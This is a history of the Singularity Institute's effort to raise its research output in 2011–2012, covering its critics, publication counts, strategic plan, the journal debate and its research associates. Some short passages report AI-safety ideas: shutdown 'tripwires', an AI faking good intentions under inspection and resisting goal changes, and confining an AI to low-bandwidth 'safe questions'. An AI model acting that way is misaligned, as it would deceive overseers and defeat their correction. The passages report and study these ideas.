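# How the Singularity Institute Tried to Raise Its Research Output under Luke Muehlhauser, 2011–2012

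## The institute and the complaint about its output in early 2011

The Singularity Institute (SI) was a small charity in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its full name in 2011 was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, so many people called it SIAI. In early 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

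SI was concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can do. Michael Vassar, SI's president, argued in the opening letter of its *Strategic Plan* (2011) that once machines are better than people at designing AI, they can improve their own intelligence, and the improved machines can do so again. SI called this hypothesised runaway process an intelligence explosion. Its outcome would depend greatly on the resulting system's goals, and SI called a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humans Friendly AI. Its staff thought the hard part was building a system that could keep rewriting its own code without its overall goal drifting.

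The founders set out to design an AI, not to write papers for academics. A note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, a planning document that predates SI, describes the strategy after July 2000 as a private team designing a "seed AI", a program meant to improve itself. Yudkowsky also worked for a time on a new programming language, Flare, then dropped it as the wrong problem. By 2011 SI's staff regarded building a Friendly AI as a later project that might cost several million dollars a year once they had done the groundwork and assembled the right team.

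Much of what outsiders saw of SI in early 2011 was not research. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on emerging technology that drew about 1,000 people. It had founded LessWrong, an online community with over 100,000 visitors a month, which grew up around a long series of essays on rational thinking by Yudkowsky, SI's best-known researcher. He was turning those essays into two books, and SI ran two rationality training camps that summer.

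SI had four full-time employees, with salaries from about $36,000 to $80,000. A handful of other people received room and board, and some of them also got $1,500 a month. SI spent around $500,000 a year. Its income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of SI's tax filings, found the finances sound on the whole, but noted the reliance on a few large donors and a reported theft of $118,803 in 2009.

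### What the critics said

The salary and budget figures come from notes that Holden Karnofsky took in February 2011. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, an American organisation that assesses charities for donors. GiveWell's followers had repeatedly asked what it thought of SI, according to its blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010). Karnofsky spoke mainly to Jasen Murray, who ran SI's programme for visiting fellows (people who lived and worked with the institute for a few months).

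Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could threaten human existence and that a Friendly one, built first, would be enormously beneficial, but he doubted that SI's particular work would help. He knew little about AI himself, so he looked to people who should know more. He found that the famous ones mostly ignored SI's arguments and the ones he knew personally mostly disagreed with them. Many impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few endorsed SI's mission and its ability to carry it out.

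His complaint about output followed from this. He saw little that he would call "impressive", by which he meant success at something that many have tried and few have managed. Patents, publications and commercially viable inventions would all have counted. SI had few publications, and they were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. He thought a team with rare insight ought to be able to turn some of it into achievements that strangers can recognise, though he did not claim that Friendly AI required such achievements. He also thought that trying to do so would hold SI to a standard other than its own intuitions.

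SI's side largely conceded the point. Murray said that a push to publish in traditional academic journals was already under way, and blamed the thin record partly on frequent changes of direction, citing Flare as an example. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were working on getting SI's ideas into academic venues, and two others were preparing material for AGI-11, that year's academic conference on artificial general intelligence. SI's side did not concede the point about patents and products, arguing that knowledge useful for building AGI in general might hasten the development of unfriendly AGI. Karnofsky replied that SI could sell something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software.

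How far Murray spoke for SI is disputed. Louie Helm, who became its director of development later that year, complained that Karnofsky had interviewed an employee who did not understand SI's plans or finances. Karnofsky answered that Vassar had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had both sent corrections before publication. The notes therefore seem to be a fair record of SI's position. Friendly readers noticed the gap too. In a LessWrong discussion, *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one commenter was surprised that nobody had addressed Karnofsky's main point, and summed up Murray's answer as "we're working on it".

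Karnofsky raised the question again in May, this time with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of SI's most prominent supporters. Tallinn had become a donor after going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of SI's ideas and finding none. Karnofsky opened their call, later published as an edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), by asking whether SI had produced specific papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said that he knew little of SI's research output and that he thought its most important contribution, by far, was to have pointed out the problem.

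This is fairly strong evidence, because Tallinn had every reason to name a finished result if he knew of one. He did mention a decision theory that SI was developing for systems able to inspect and rewrite their own code. He also wanted to see more tools, and chose them over awareness when asked to pick between the two. His example was "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if its behaviour strayed from what its makers expected.

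The two men disagreed about whether anyone could make such tools yet. Karnofsky compared the attempt to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn put the chance that an AGI disaster would kill humanity in the double digits, and said that a patient with a terminal disease does not wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and would co-found the AI company Anthropic a decade later, went further than Karnofsky. He thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to whatever AI was eventually built.

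Karnofsky said he was struggling to evaluate the team's credentials and saw few of the technical accomplishments he would expect from people hoping to innovate in AI. Tallinn, a programmer for most of his life, vouched for their intelligence and their grasp of the problems. His word was no substitute for a published result, which Karnofsky could have shown to an expert of his own choosing. In the emails that followed, they discussed whether an AI that only answers questions would be safe, which Karnofsky took up again in his public critique of SI in May 2012. Karnofsky concluded, as quoted in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, that he and Tallinn disagreed more about philosophy and how people would use AI than about computer science. If so, a stronger publication record might have raised his opinion of the team without persuading him that its strategy was right.

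The bluntest version of the complaint came from SI's own community in November 2011, when a LessWrong user called quartz posted a question for SI's new director, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor* (2011). Quartz wrote that essentially no academics believed SI was doing high-quality research. This would hamper SI's plan to find recruits through professors, and it probably also meant that SI was doing little high-quality work. Academics might overlook good work in an unfamiliar field, so the second conclusion needs further support. Quartz cited a recent talk in which Yudkowsky had said that most of what one must know to build a Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI, not a separate science of friendliness. In that case, ordinary researchers in AI and machine learning should be able to recognise good work from SI, and they were not doing so.

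Shulman, by then on SI's research staff, replied by naming sympathetic academics, and conceded that SI had no PhDs on staff. His examples are evidence against the claim that academics dismissed SI altogether, but weaker evidence against what quartz had actually written, because a professor can think the risks of AI are worth studying and still think little of SI's research on them.

Asked to say more, quartz described the goal as a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI that could stand beside the standard works on causality, computation and machine learning within 15 years. This demand for technical depth was separate from a demand for journal articles, and SI could have met either one alone. The following month another reader, bryjnar, asked where the progress was if SI was so focused on solving the most important problems in mathematics and computer science. Luke Muehlhauser, the new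 director, agreed with the complaint. He thought "you don't publish enough research" might well be many people's real reason for rejecting SI, although Yudkowsky had once argued that complaints such as the lack of PhDs were not the real reason.

### What SI had published by then

The same director later counted SI's peer-reviewed publications, meaning papers accepted after review by other researchers, whether for a journal, a book or a conference. For the years from 2000 to 2011 he found five:

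- Yudkowsky, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a chapter in the book *Artificial General Intelligence*
- Yudkowsky, "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks", a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*
- Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the same book
- Daniel Dewey, "Learning What to Value", in the proceedings of AGI-11
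- Yudkowsky, "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", also in the proceedings of AGI-11

The two conference papers date from August 2011, so when Karnofsky complained in February, the count was three in about a decade. All three were book chapters by one man, and none was newer than 2008. Two of them had appeared in a single volume co-edited by Nick Bostrom, the director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which was SI's main academic collaborator. Dewey was a research associate, an unsalaried outsider affiliated with SI, rather than a research fellow, SI's title for a salaried researcher on its staff. The staff's own total for the whole period was therefore four.

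The Singularity Institute gave its own list of its best work in its August 2011 plan. Of the six "foundational publications" it named, only Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk is among the five. The others were released without journal review, as working papers or in similar form. They include *Creating Friendly AI* (2001); *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly; *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky's account of rational choice; and Shulman's *Basic AI Drives and Catastrophic Risks* (2010).

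The sixth, Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2009), is the most mathematical. It concerns an agent that can be described as seeking the highest value of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. De Blanc showed that if those numbers have no upper limit, under certain assumptions the expected utility of any course of action is undefined, so the agent has no basis for choosing. This was the kind of formal result quartz was asking for, though it was short and de Blanc was a visiting fellow.

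The count of five also leaves out some conference papers. The outsider's review of SI's filings lists four that SI's people presented in 2009 at European and Asia-Pacific meetings on computing and philosophy, on subjects such as arms control and machine ethics. Including them would make the record fuller but would not do much to answer Karnofsky, who had already discounted the philosophy.

### From visiting fellow to director

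Luke Muehlhauser, the director who answered quartz, had no connection with SI at the start of 2011 beyond writing on LessWrong as lukeprog. He was living in Los Angeles and had assumed he was not special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow, until Helm persuaded him to apply over Skype. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled that SI's lack of journal publications had been his biggest worry about it when he first became involved.

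Muehlhauser arrived in April 2011, and later admitted that what he saw inside the institute made him uncomfortable about suggesting that people donate. As a visiting fellow he helped to teach the rationality camps and spent over a hundred hours working with everyone in the organisation on its first strategic plan. In August, *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* (2011), a fundraising appeal on LessWrong, asked readers to pay for him to join the staff. The appeal listed research writing first among the things he could do: a chapter already accepted for an academic volume, a paper on existential risk and philanthropy, and a report on the unsolved problems of Friendly AI. One reader gave $10,000 and another pledged $1,000 a month.

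Others in the same thread asked for evidence that the camps had worked, and received much the same answer as Karnofsky had about research. Staff had favourable reports from participants and planned to survey them again after a year, along with a comparison group of applicants who had passed the first round of screening but not the last. One critic objected that SI was calling the camp a success before the data existed.

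SI hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow in September, along with Shulman. Murray left at about the same time, and Vassar gave up his salary to start a medical company, though he kept the title of president. In November the board made Muehlhauser Executive Director, within nine months of his first contact with SI. He acknowledged that the promotion deprived the research team of one of its few writers.

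A LessWrong user asked whether it would look bad to have a recent intern in charge. Muehlhauser said that SI put people where they could do the most good, however recently they had arrived. He had never managed anything before and had been reluctant to take the job. In 2012 he described his method as reading what experts advised, consulting people who had already solved the problem, and doing what they said. When he phoned SI's official advisors after his appointment, most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

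## The August 2011 strategic plan and the argument over journals

The board ratified the strategic plan that Muehlhauser had helped write as a visiting fellow, and SI released it on 26 August 2011. In the announcement on LessWrong, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), SI thanked Muehlhauser and Helm in particular and asked for comments.

The Singularity Institute's plan had three core strategies: solving open research problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields, attracting people and money, and running the organisation better. For the research strategy, SI would first work out what the open problems were, then look for people able to solve them at universities, programming contests and mathematics olympiads. It would also try to estimate how large the risk from AI was. The plan listed papers for academic readers as part of attracting people and money, alongside the Summit,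 the website and the volunteer programme. SI seems to have thought of these papers mainly as a way to explain ideas it already had.

Even so, SI put "public-facing research" first among its four priorities for 2011–2012, ahead of outreach and fundraising, organisational effectiveness, and the Summit. It argued that publishing more would advance its mission directly and "improve the credibility of our organization", which would help it raise money and work with the most talented researchers. It did not say how many papers it meant to publish, on what subjects, or by when.

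How much SI would do depended on its income. At Level One, with fundraising steady, it would invite four to eight more research associates, redesign its website, and expand the Summit and the volunteer programme. Yudkowsky would finish his rationality books and return to research on Friendly AI. Level Two required a lasting $500,000 increase in fundraising. SI would then hire two more full-time researchers, offer large prizes for solving important problems, host tenured professors on sabbatical, hold workshops, and run a two-week summer programme for students who had excelled in mathematics or computing contests. Because Level One included no new salaried researchers, any rise in output on a steady budget would have to come from unpaid associates, from Yudkowsky's return to research, or from existing staff writing more.

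Readers on LessWrong were mostly pleased. One had given $500 in January, had been put off by the GiveWell interviews, and now gave another $500 because SI seemed to be reacting to its critics. Another reader doubted the prizes, arguing that people who enjoy hard problems want a well-posed problem more than cash, and that most of the effort in getting help from mathematicians online had gone into stating the question formally. This reader wanted SI to formalise and publicise its problems before offering money. SI replied that this work had begun. A third commenter thought that formalising the problems was by far the hardest part, which also mattered in the argument about journals.

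### Journals or working papers

Before Muehlhauser worked at SI, he argued publicly about where it should publish, taking both sides within a few weeks. In March 2011 he made the case for mainstream journals on LessWrong, and that December he repeated his four reasons in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. He said that some donors would take SI more seriously and that it would look more credible in general. He also said that short, well-referenced papers would save staff from answering the same questions repeatedly, and that other researchers would understand the problems more easily and might help solve them.

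Most of the March post was practical advice. The easiest way to get into a journal was to be a respected academic already, or to find a coauthor who was. Failing that, an author should read hundreds of articles to absorb the style, cite the existing literature, send a good draft to the philosophers it discussed, and start with the less prestigious journals. Muehlhauser's worked example was *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal about what a Friendly AI should aim at. He thought journals would object to its private vocabulary. Yudkowsky had written "spread" where a philosopher would write "uncertainty", and "muddle" for "inconsistency".

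Translating the paper into ordinary philosophical terms also exposed a problem in its ideas. Yudkowsky imagined someone who wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. He said this person's "volition" is for box B. A philosopher would say that the person wants the diamond as an end, and wants box A only as a means, because of a false belief. But Yudkowsky also counted as "extrapolation" what people would want if they had grown up together for longer, which could change their ends as well as their beliefs about means. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers have good reasons to keep these two things apart. Correcting someone's mistake about a box is much less contentious than acting on desires the person has never had.

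Yudkowsky was unconvinced. He suggested that anyone who published in a philosophy journal would then have to write a separate essay for the people who actually wanted to understand the ideas. He thought SI's real audience was the general public and competent AGI researchers, not philosophers. Muehlhauser answered that AGI researchers were the people who read journals such as *Minds and Machines*. Yudkowsky also said that only he and Shulman could write such papers, and he was busy with his book.

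By April Muehlhauser had heard SI's side. In *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011) he listed four points:

- Work that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had put on websites seemed to have had more attention and more influence than their articles in print.
- Journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise.
- Journals are averse to novelty, and reviewers are biased.
- It is easier to collaborate with established academics, and to influence them, as Shulman was already doing.

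One commenter illustrated the first point with the example of a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers, whose dissertation on acting under moral uncertainty named John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as its three inspirations. No journal had reviewed *Creating Friendly AI*, yet the student discussed Yudkowsky at greater length than the other two. The same commenter still wanted SI to publish in mainstream venues. Others mentioned Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces, and simply posted the proof online.

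The best reply in favour of journals came from a commenter who thought that papers usually improve when their authors have to answer detailed criticisms from reviewers. Peer review also helps readers from outside the field, such as Karnofsky. They cannot easily tell whether an author has misdescribed a rival position or cited only the convenient literature, so they reasonably give more weight to a paper that reviewers have checked. Perelman's case does little to weaken this argument, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line wherever it appears, and little of what SI had written was proof. Even in Perelman's case, as another commenter noted, the prize committee waited until the result had stood for years in published form.

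In the December video, Muehlhauser, by then the director, argued mostly against publishing in journals. He wanted SI to publish more research, but mostly as blog posts and working papers. Journals, he said, delay publication by 4 months to 2 years, and authors spend dozens of hours on small changes after the main ideas are on paper. Academics accept this because they need tenure, which SI's researchers did not need. He would turn a working paper into a journal article only if the effort and delay were small.

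His model was the Polymath Project. In 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over the next 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had solved the problem and a harder one. Muehlhauser said that SI had already done something similar, though more slowly, when Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory on LessWrong and readers proposed solutions. The comparison is fair for decision theory but harder to extend to the rest of SI's work, because SI was still trying to state most of its problems as precisely as Gowers had stated his.

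Muehlhauser also estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written". He said the conceptual work was done and SI lacked only people to write it up. The commenter bryjnar, who had asked where the progress was, thought submitting Yudkowsky's draft on decision theory to a journal would benefit the draft, and that making it public would at least let outsiders assess it. Another commenter predicted that SI would consider most real progress too dangerous to release. Bryjnar saw a dilemma in this, since SI could not win over funders and researchers with results it kept secret. Muehlhauser replied that much of the research could be done in the open. A third suggestion was that SI could earn trust for its hidden work by being visibly rigorous in what it published. This seems the most useful answer anyone gave, though it depends on SI having rigorous work to publish.

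### What SI did in 2012

SI's practice in 2012 was kinder to peer review than the video would suggest. Its people had papers due out in a Springer book, in conference proceedings and in several journals, and it paid a philosopher to write up Yudkowsky's decision theory for academic readers. Blog posts continued alongside. In MIRI's *Progress Report, February 2012* (2012), for instance, there are three LessWrong posts by Muehlhauser and one by Shulman. (The institute's website now carries these reports under its later name.)

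Muehlhauser explained how he reconciled the two in a LessWrong exchange in June 2012, after a critic had called papers a terrible way to discuss anything. He said that almost all research on Friendly AI happened outside papers, in conversation and on mailing lists. SI wrote papers to reach clever, busy people who ignore anything without peer review, to save time on repeated explanations, to gain some prestige, to show that it could do serious research, and to force itself to write clearly. He did not list producing original research as a reason. The critic knew of a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year getting one article accepted. Muehlhauser answered that if a journal wanted 30 hours of changes that did not improve the paper, SI would go elsewhere, since nobody at SI needed the publication for their career.

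The critic also asked who had joined the cause because of a paper. Muehlhauser named Nick Beckstead and Jason Gaverick Matheny, who had both joined because of an article by Bostrom, and said he had other evidence he could not yet share. The two cases are some evidence that papers recruit people, but Bostrom had a post at Oxford, and SI's authors could not expect the same reception.

Later evidence favours parts of both positions. Muehlhauser confirmed the delays in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), admitting that some publications scheduled for 2012 had slipped into 2013. That April, MIRI (2013) judged its explanatory papers highly useful because thousands of people read them on its website and staff sent them to dozens of contacts each month, not because many people came across them in journals or books. This supports what Muehlhauser had said in April 2011 about websites. It does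 not settle whether peer review helped, because some of those contacts may have read the papers only because they were peer-reviewed.

The estimate of 30 to 40 papers waiting to be written looks optimistic. Muehlhauser's *Desired articles on AI risk?* (2012), posted almost a year after the video, listed 17 forthcoming books and articles on the subject, many by people outside SI, and 26 more that he wished somebody were writing. If the thinking behind those 26 was finished, a shortage of writers had held up most of the backlog for a year. But several of the titles are open questions, such as "Will Values Converge?" and "When will whole brain emulation be possible?" (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), which SI probably had not already answered. One commenter complained that another title fixed its conclusion in advance. Someone replied that this was fine if the research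 was complete and only the article was missing, but readers had no way of knowing whether it was.

### Progress reports and the rationality spin-off

SI also responded to its critics by telling people what it was doing. Muehlhauser began MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) with a remark he often heard from supporters, who thought the mission important but were "in the dark" about what SI did. SI then published a report every month until a newsletter replaced the reports in July 2012. It also published a list of open problems in AI risk research, appointed a long-time donor from outside the organisation as treasurer, and started an annual report, which was still unfinished in May. One LessWrong reader posted *The Singularity Institute has started publishing monthly progress reports* just to thank the staff, because the site spent so much time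 criticising them.

The reports were an improvement, but they described activity more than results. Nearly every one mentions meetings with "dozens" of advisors, supporters and collaborators. The December report also lists unpublished research on subjects from population ethics to nuclear extinction risks, with a note that most of SI's research took one to three years to reach a published paper, if it ever did. Donors could see that the staff were busy, but it was harder for them to judge the quality of the research.

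In May 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that the donor database, the strategic plan, the staff work logs and proper bookkeeping all came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that most of them had not been held up by a lack of money. He thought SI was "finally" reaching a basic level of organisational function.

The largest change was to stop teaching rationality. SI had said in the plan that it would encourage a separate organisation to run courses like its two camps of 2011, so that SI could concentrate on Friendly AI. Muehlhauser explained in the December video that many people did not see what rationality training had to do with AI, and that separate organisations would let donors support whichever they preferred. One commenter on the plan had pointed out that rationality training might grow into a self-supporting programme in every major city, and would then take up most of SI's attention.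 Another thought that rationality training would lose respectability if people associated it with the singularity, which many sceptics regarded as a fringe belief.

The new organisation was called "Rationality Org" and then "Rationality Group" before it became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), as MIRI's *Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) announced. It held its first summer camp in May. In MIRI's *Progress Report, May 2012* (2012), SI said the camp had surpassed its expectations. By January 2013 CFAR was a separate charity operating on its own funds.

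The spin-off took research time away from SI in the short run. Salamon and Yudkowsky led the work through the winter, developing lessons and testing them on small groups every week, in a year when research was supposed to come first. Salamon then left to run CFAR. Yudkowsky had said he would return to AI full-time once the new organisation was running. In July 2012, MIRI (2012) announced that he was planning a series of articles on open problems in Friendly AI "after a long hiatus from AI research".

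The same commenter who asked about prizes also asked why SI was not spinning off the Summit, which SI had listed as one of its four priorities. SI said that it might do so eventually. A few months later, Singularity University, a Californian organisation that teaches about emerging technology, approached SI about buying the Summit. The sale closed in December 2012, sixteen months after the plan, and most of the proceeds went into a fund for Friendly AI researchers.

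### How much of the plan SI carried out

In April 2013 MIRI said it had "largely accomplished" the plan's short-term goals. For each item specific enough to check, the table compares the plan with what SI reported.

| Item in the plan | What happened | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite 4–8 more research associates | Four joined in January 2012, and Kaj Sotala by April | Met | MIRI, April 2012 |
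| Redesign the website | The new site went live in July 2012 | Met | MIRI, July 2012 |
| Start a separate rationality organisation | CFAR was independent by January 2013 | Met | MIRI, January 2013 |
| Keep a database of donors | SI finished it in December 2011 | Met | MIRI, December 2011 |
| Produce materials for LessWrong meetups | Sotala and others published a guide in May 2012 | Met | MIRI, May 2012 |
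| Yudkowsky finishes his books and returns to Friendly AI | He returned to AI research, but with no finished book announced | Half met | MIRI, April 2013 |
| Hold workshops on AI (Level Two) | Four people attended a mathematics workshop in November 2012 | Met | MIRI, April 2013 |
| Run a summer programme for gifted students (Level Two) | A rationality camp for mathematically gifted pupils was in preparation | Changed | MIRI, April 2012 |
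| Hire two more full-time researchers (Level Two) | SI hired Shulman and Muehlhauser, who soon became director | Doubtful | Muehlhauser, December 2011 |

MIRI's *Progress Report, January 2012* (2012) lists the four associates of January 2012 as Paul Christiano, Tyrrell McAllister, János Kramár and Mihály Bárász. Sotala brought the total to five, which met the target of four to eight, although that target covered only the number of associates and not what they would write.

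SI had also copied a list of good practices from Charity Navigator, an American service that rates charities, but its record on these was patchier. It wanted five independent board members and added one in December 2011 and another in January 2012, but did not report how many it then had. It wanted to publish independently audited accounts, but had not done so by July 2012. A reader of Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) had a friend in accounting who said he would never give to a charity without an audit. SI replied that it was hiring a bookkeeper to put its books in order, that an audit was expensive for a charity of its size, and that worried donors could earmark their gifts for one. After the theft, an audit might have reassured people more than progress reports. SI had also promised to publish policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, records,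 privacy and officers' pay, but did not mention any of them in its January 2013 review of the year.

It is unclear whether SI ever reached Level Two. MIRI reported that the summer 2011 drive raised $250,000, including matching funds. The winter drive that followed raised $143,048.84. The July 2012 drive passed its $300,000 target, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Muehlhauser called 2012 the most successful year yet for fundraising, but these figures suggest steady growth rather than a jump of $500,000. SI still did some of the cheaper things it had reserved for Level Two, including the workshops, which cost about $5,000 each. It seems to have dropped the large prizes and the places for professors on sabbatical, which would have cost much more and do not appear in either of the reviews it published in 2013.

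Of the targets that it is unclear whether SI met, hiring extra researchers was the most important. SI hired two people within weeks of releasing the plan, so it could claim to have met the target on a steady budget. But Muehlhauser became director after two months, and Salamon left for CFAR during 2012. SI hired Sotala as a research fellow late that year, which left it with roughly as many salaried researchers as in the autumn of 2011.

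Much of the rest was too vague to judge. The plan gave no measure for "solve open research problems," cultivating LessWrong, or building relationships with people interested in effective charity. In May 2012 Karnofsky complained that SI's goals were vague. SI got an answer of sorts on estimating the level of AI risk. Stuart Armstrong of FHI presented a study of past predictions at the 2012 Summit, and the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) concluded from it that nobody should place much confidence in any date for human-level AI. SI also made some headway in clarifying the open problems, since Muehlhauser published his list in December 2011. But in April 2013 Yudkowsky was still drafting an explanation of one of the central problems, how a system that rewrites itself can trust the reasoning of its successor.

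For the first priority, SI had promised only to publish more, so any increase would have been enough. In the report for March 2012, MIRI (2012) said that its fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than in all previous years combined. Muehlhauser repeated the comparison in January 2013, with the exception for delayed papers. The earlier total was five, which an organisation with a handful of writers could exceed in a year. MIRI's "largely accomplished" is fair for Level One and for the ordinary running of a charity. SI also kept its promise to publish more research, but it had never said how much work was needed or how good it had to be.

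## Unpaid research associates and hourly remote researchers

SI wanted more research than its staff could write and had little money to pay for it. One response was the research associates programme, announced in 2011 and already running by the time of the August plan. Associates were unpaid, but SI encouraged their work on Friendly AI in other ways, such as paying for travel to conferences where they presented relevant papers. When a LessWrong reader asked whether associates got enough support to do research full-time, the answer was that SI could not afford this, but the programme let it support some additional research at almost no extra cost. Another reader argued that SI badly needed outside help and that keeping its work secret would do more harm than good, because its output over ten years suggested that its own people were unlikely to find every necessary idea in time.

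The Singularity Institute wanted its new associates to work on AI, decision theory and related fields, and its plan set a target of four to eight. Its monthly reports named five: Christiano, McAllister, Kramár and Bárász (who worked at Google in Switzerland) in January 2012, and Sotala, described as a new associate that April. The reports left out a Google programmer who wrote on LessWrong as cousin_it and joined on 1 December 2011. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, seems to have joined at about the same time. That makes six or seven new associates since the plan, towards the top of the target range. Daniel Dewey was already an associate, and Joshua Fox was one by 2012.

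Not everything the associates did was research. By April, Christiano was helping SI's staff to design SPARC, the camp for mathematically gifted school pupils.

### Newcomb's problem and the halting oracle

The associates' most technical work in these months was a LessWrong post by cousin_it, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). It deals with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Before the player chooses, a predictor with an excellent record prepares two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000. Box 2 holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the player to take only box 2, and nothing if it expects the player to take both.

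| | Predictor expected box 2 only | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes box 2 only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Causal decision theory holds that an agent should consider only what its act will cause, so it recommends taking both. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

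Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent following it treats its choice as determining the output of a computation that a good predictor must also have run or imitated. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, is similar. The agent asks which output of its own program would make the whole world turn out best, and doesn't change that question based on what it has since observed.

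UDT was hard to turn into mathematics. In a deterministic world, the agent's code already settles what it will do. Suppose it will take both boxes. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so it is true that if the agent takes one box, Santa Claus will appear (cousin_it's example). It is also true that if the agent takes one box, it will get nothing. An agent that found a proof of this second statement would take both boxes, which would make the statement true. An earlier version of the theory had the agent look only at proofs up to a certain length, but the limit was arbitrary.

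In the new version the world is a short computer program, U, which runs the agent program, A, once to make the forecast and once to make the choice. The forecast is therefore always right, and only the $1,000,000 and $1,000 cells of the table can occur. The agent has the code of both programs and a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, which no real computer can do in general. The agent can use the oracle to find out whether a formal system S, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, proves a given statement, by asking whether a program that searches through every possible proof and stops when it finds one of that statement would ever stop. It then follows three steps.

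1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that S proves will follow if the agent takes it. If any action has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The result depends on the perverse-looking opening rule, which cousin_it called playing chicken with the universe. From the code of U alone, S can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. But S might also prove something silly, such as that taking one box pays $42. Since one box cannot pay both amounts, S would then have proved that the agent does not take one box. The chicken rule makes the agent do anything S proves it will not do, so S would have proved a falsehood. As long as S proves only truths, then, it proves no silly payoffs, and the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

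One reader pointed out that a program that always takes one box would do just as well. cousin_it agreed but said the same agent also works in many other worlds, including a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.) Whenever S can prove what each action leads to, the agent picks the best action, even though the agent is itself part of a deterministic world.

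The method relies on a halting oracle, which nobody can build. cousin_it also had no good solution for games between different programs, and most real dealings between agents are like this. A January 2012 reply, *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, showed that the method fails if payoffs can be any real number, because the agent then can't always tell which of two payoffs is larger.

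Despite his doubts about journals, Muehlhauser thought the result was worth polishing and publishing in a mainstream one. Others in the discussion also talked about writing it up, though one wanted to work out games such as the prisoner's dilemma first. SI listed the post under "unpublished research" in its December 2011 report. The post was close to what quartz had asked SI for the month before, but it didn't add to SI's count of peer-reviewed publications.

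### Yampolskiy and Fox on safety engineering

The associates' journal papers were less mathematical. Fox wrote one of them, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The philosophy journal *Topoi* published it in August 2012. They complained that people working on machine ethics mostly argued about which human moral theory to program into machines, and seldom considered machines much smarter than people.

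The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans need only care whether robots obey the law and respect property. Yampolskiy and Fox replied that the things that keep people well behaved would not work on an AI far more powerful than humans, because people could not punish it and would have nothing to offer it in trade. Inspecting its code for good intentions might help, but an AI could learn to fake them faster than people learned to check. Yampolskiy and Fox also argued that intelligence would not make an AI kind, since AIXI, a mathematical description of a maximally intelligent agent, works with any goal. And an AI would resist having its goals changed later, just as Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people.

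Rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would fail too, because a smarter agent could find ways around them. The AI would have to want what humans want, across the whole range of human values. Working out how to build such an AI was the job of a new field they called AI safety engineering.

As a stopgap, they discussed confining an AI and asking it only "safe questions". In one example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, and asks the AI which to try first. A bad answer could waste three years, but the AI cannot slip in a dangerous design because the scientist already has both, and a reply of one bit per option leaves little room for a hidden message. The example is sound, but the method works only when people have already thought of the possible answers, and they would most want a superintelligence for questions where they have not.

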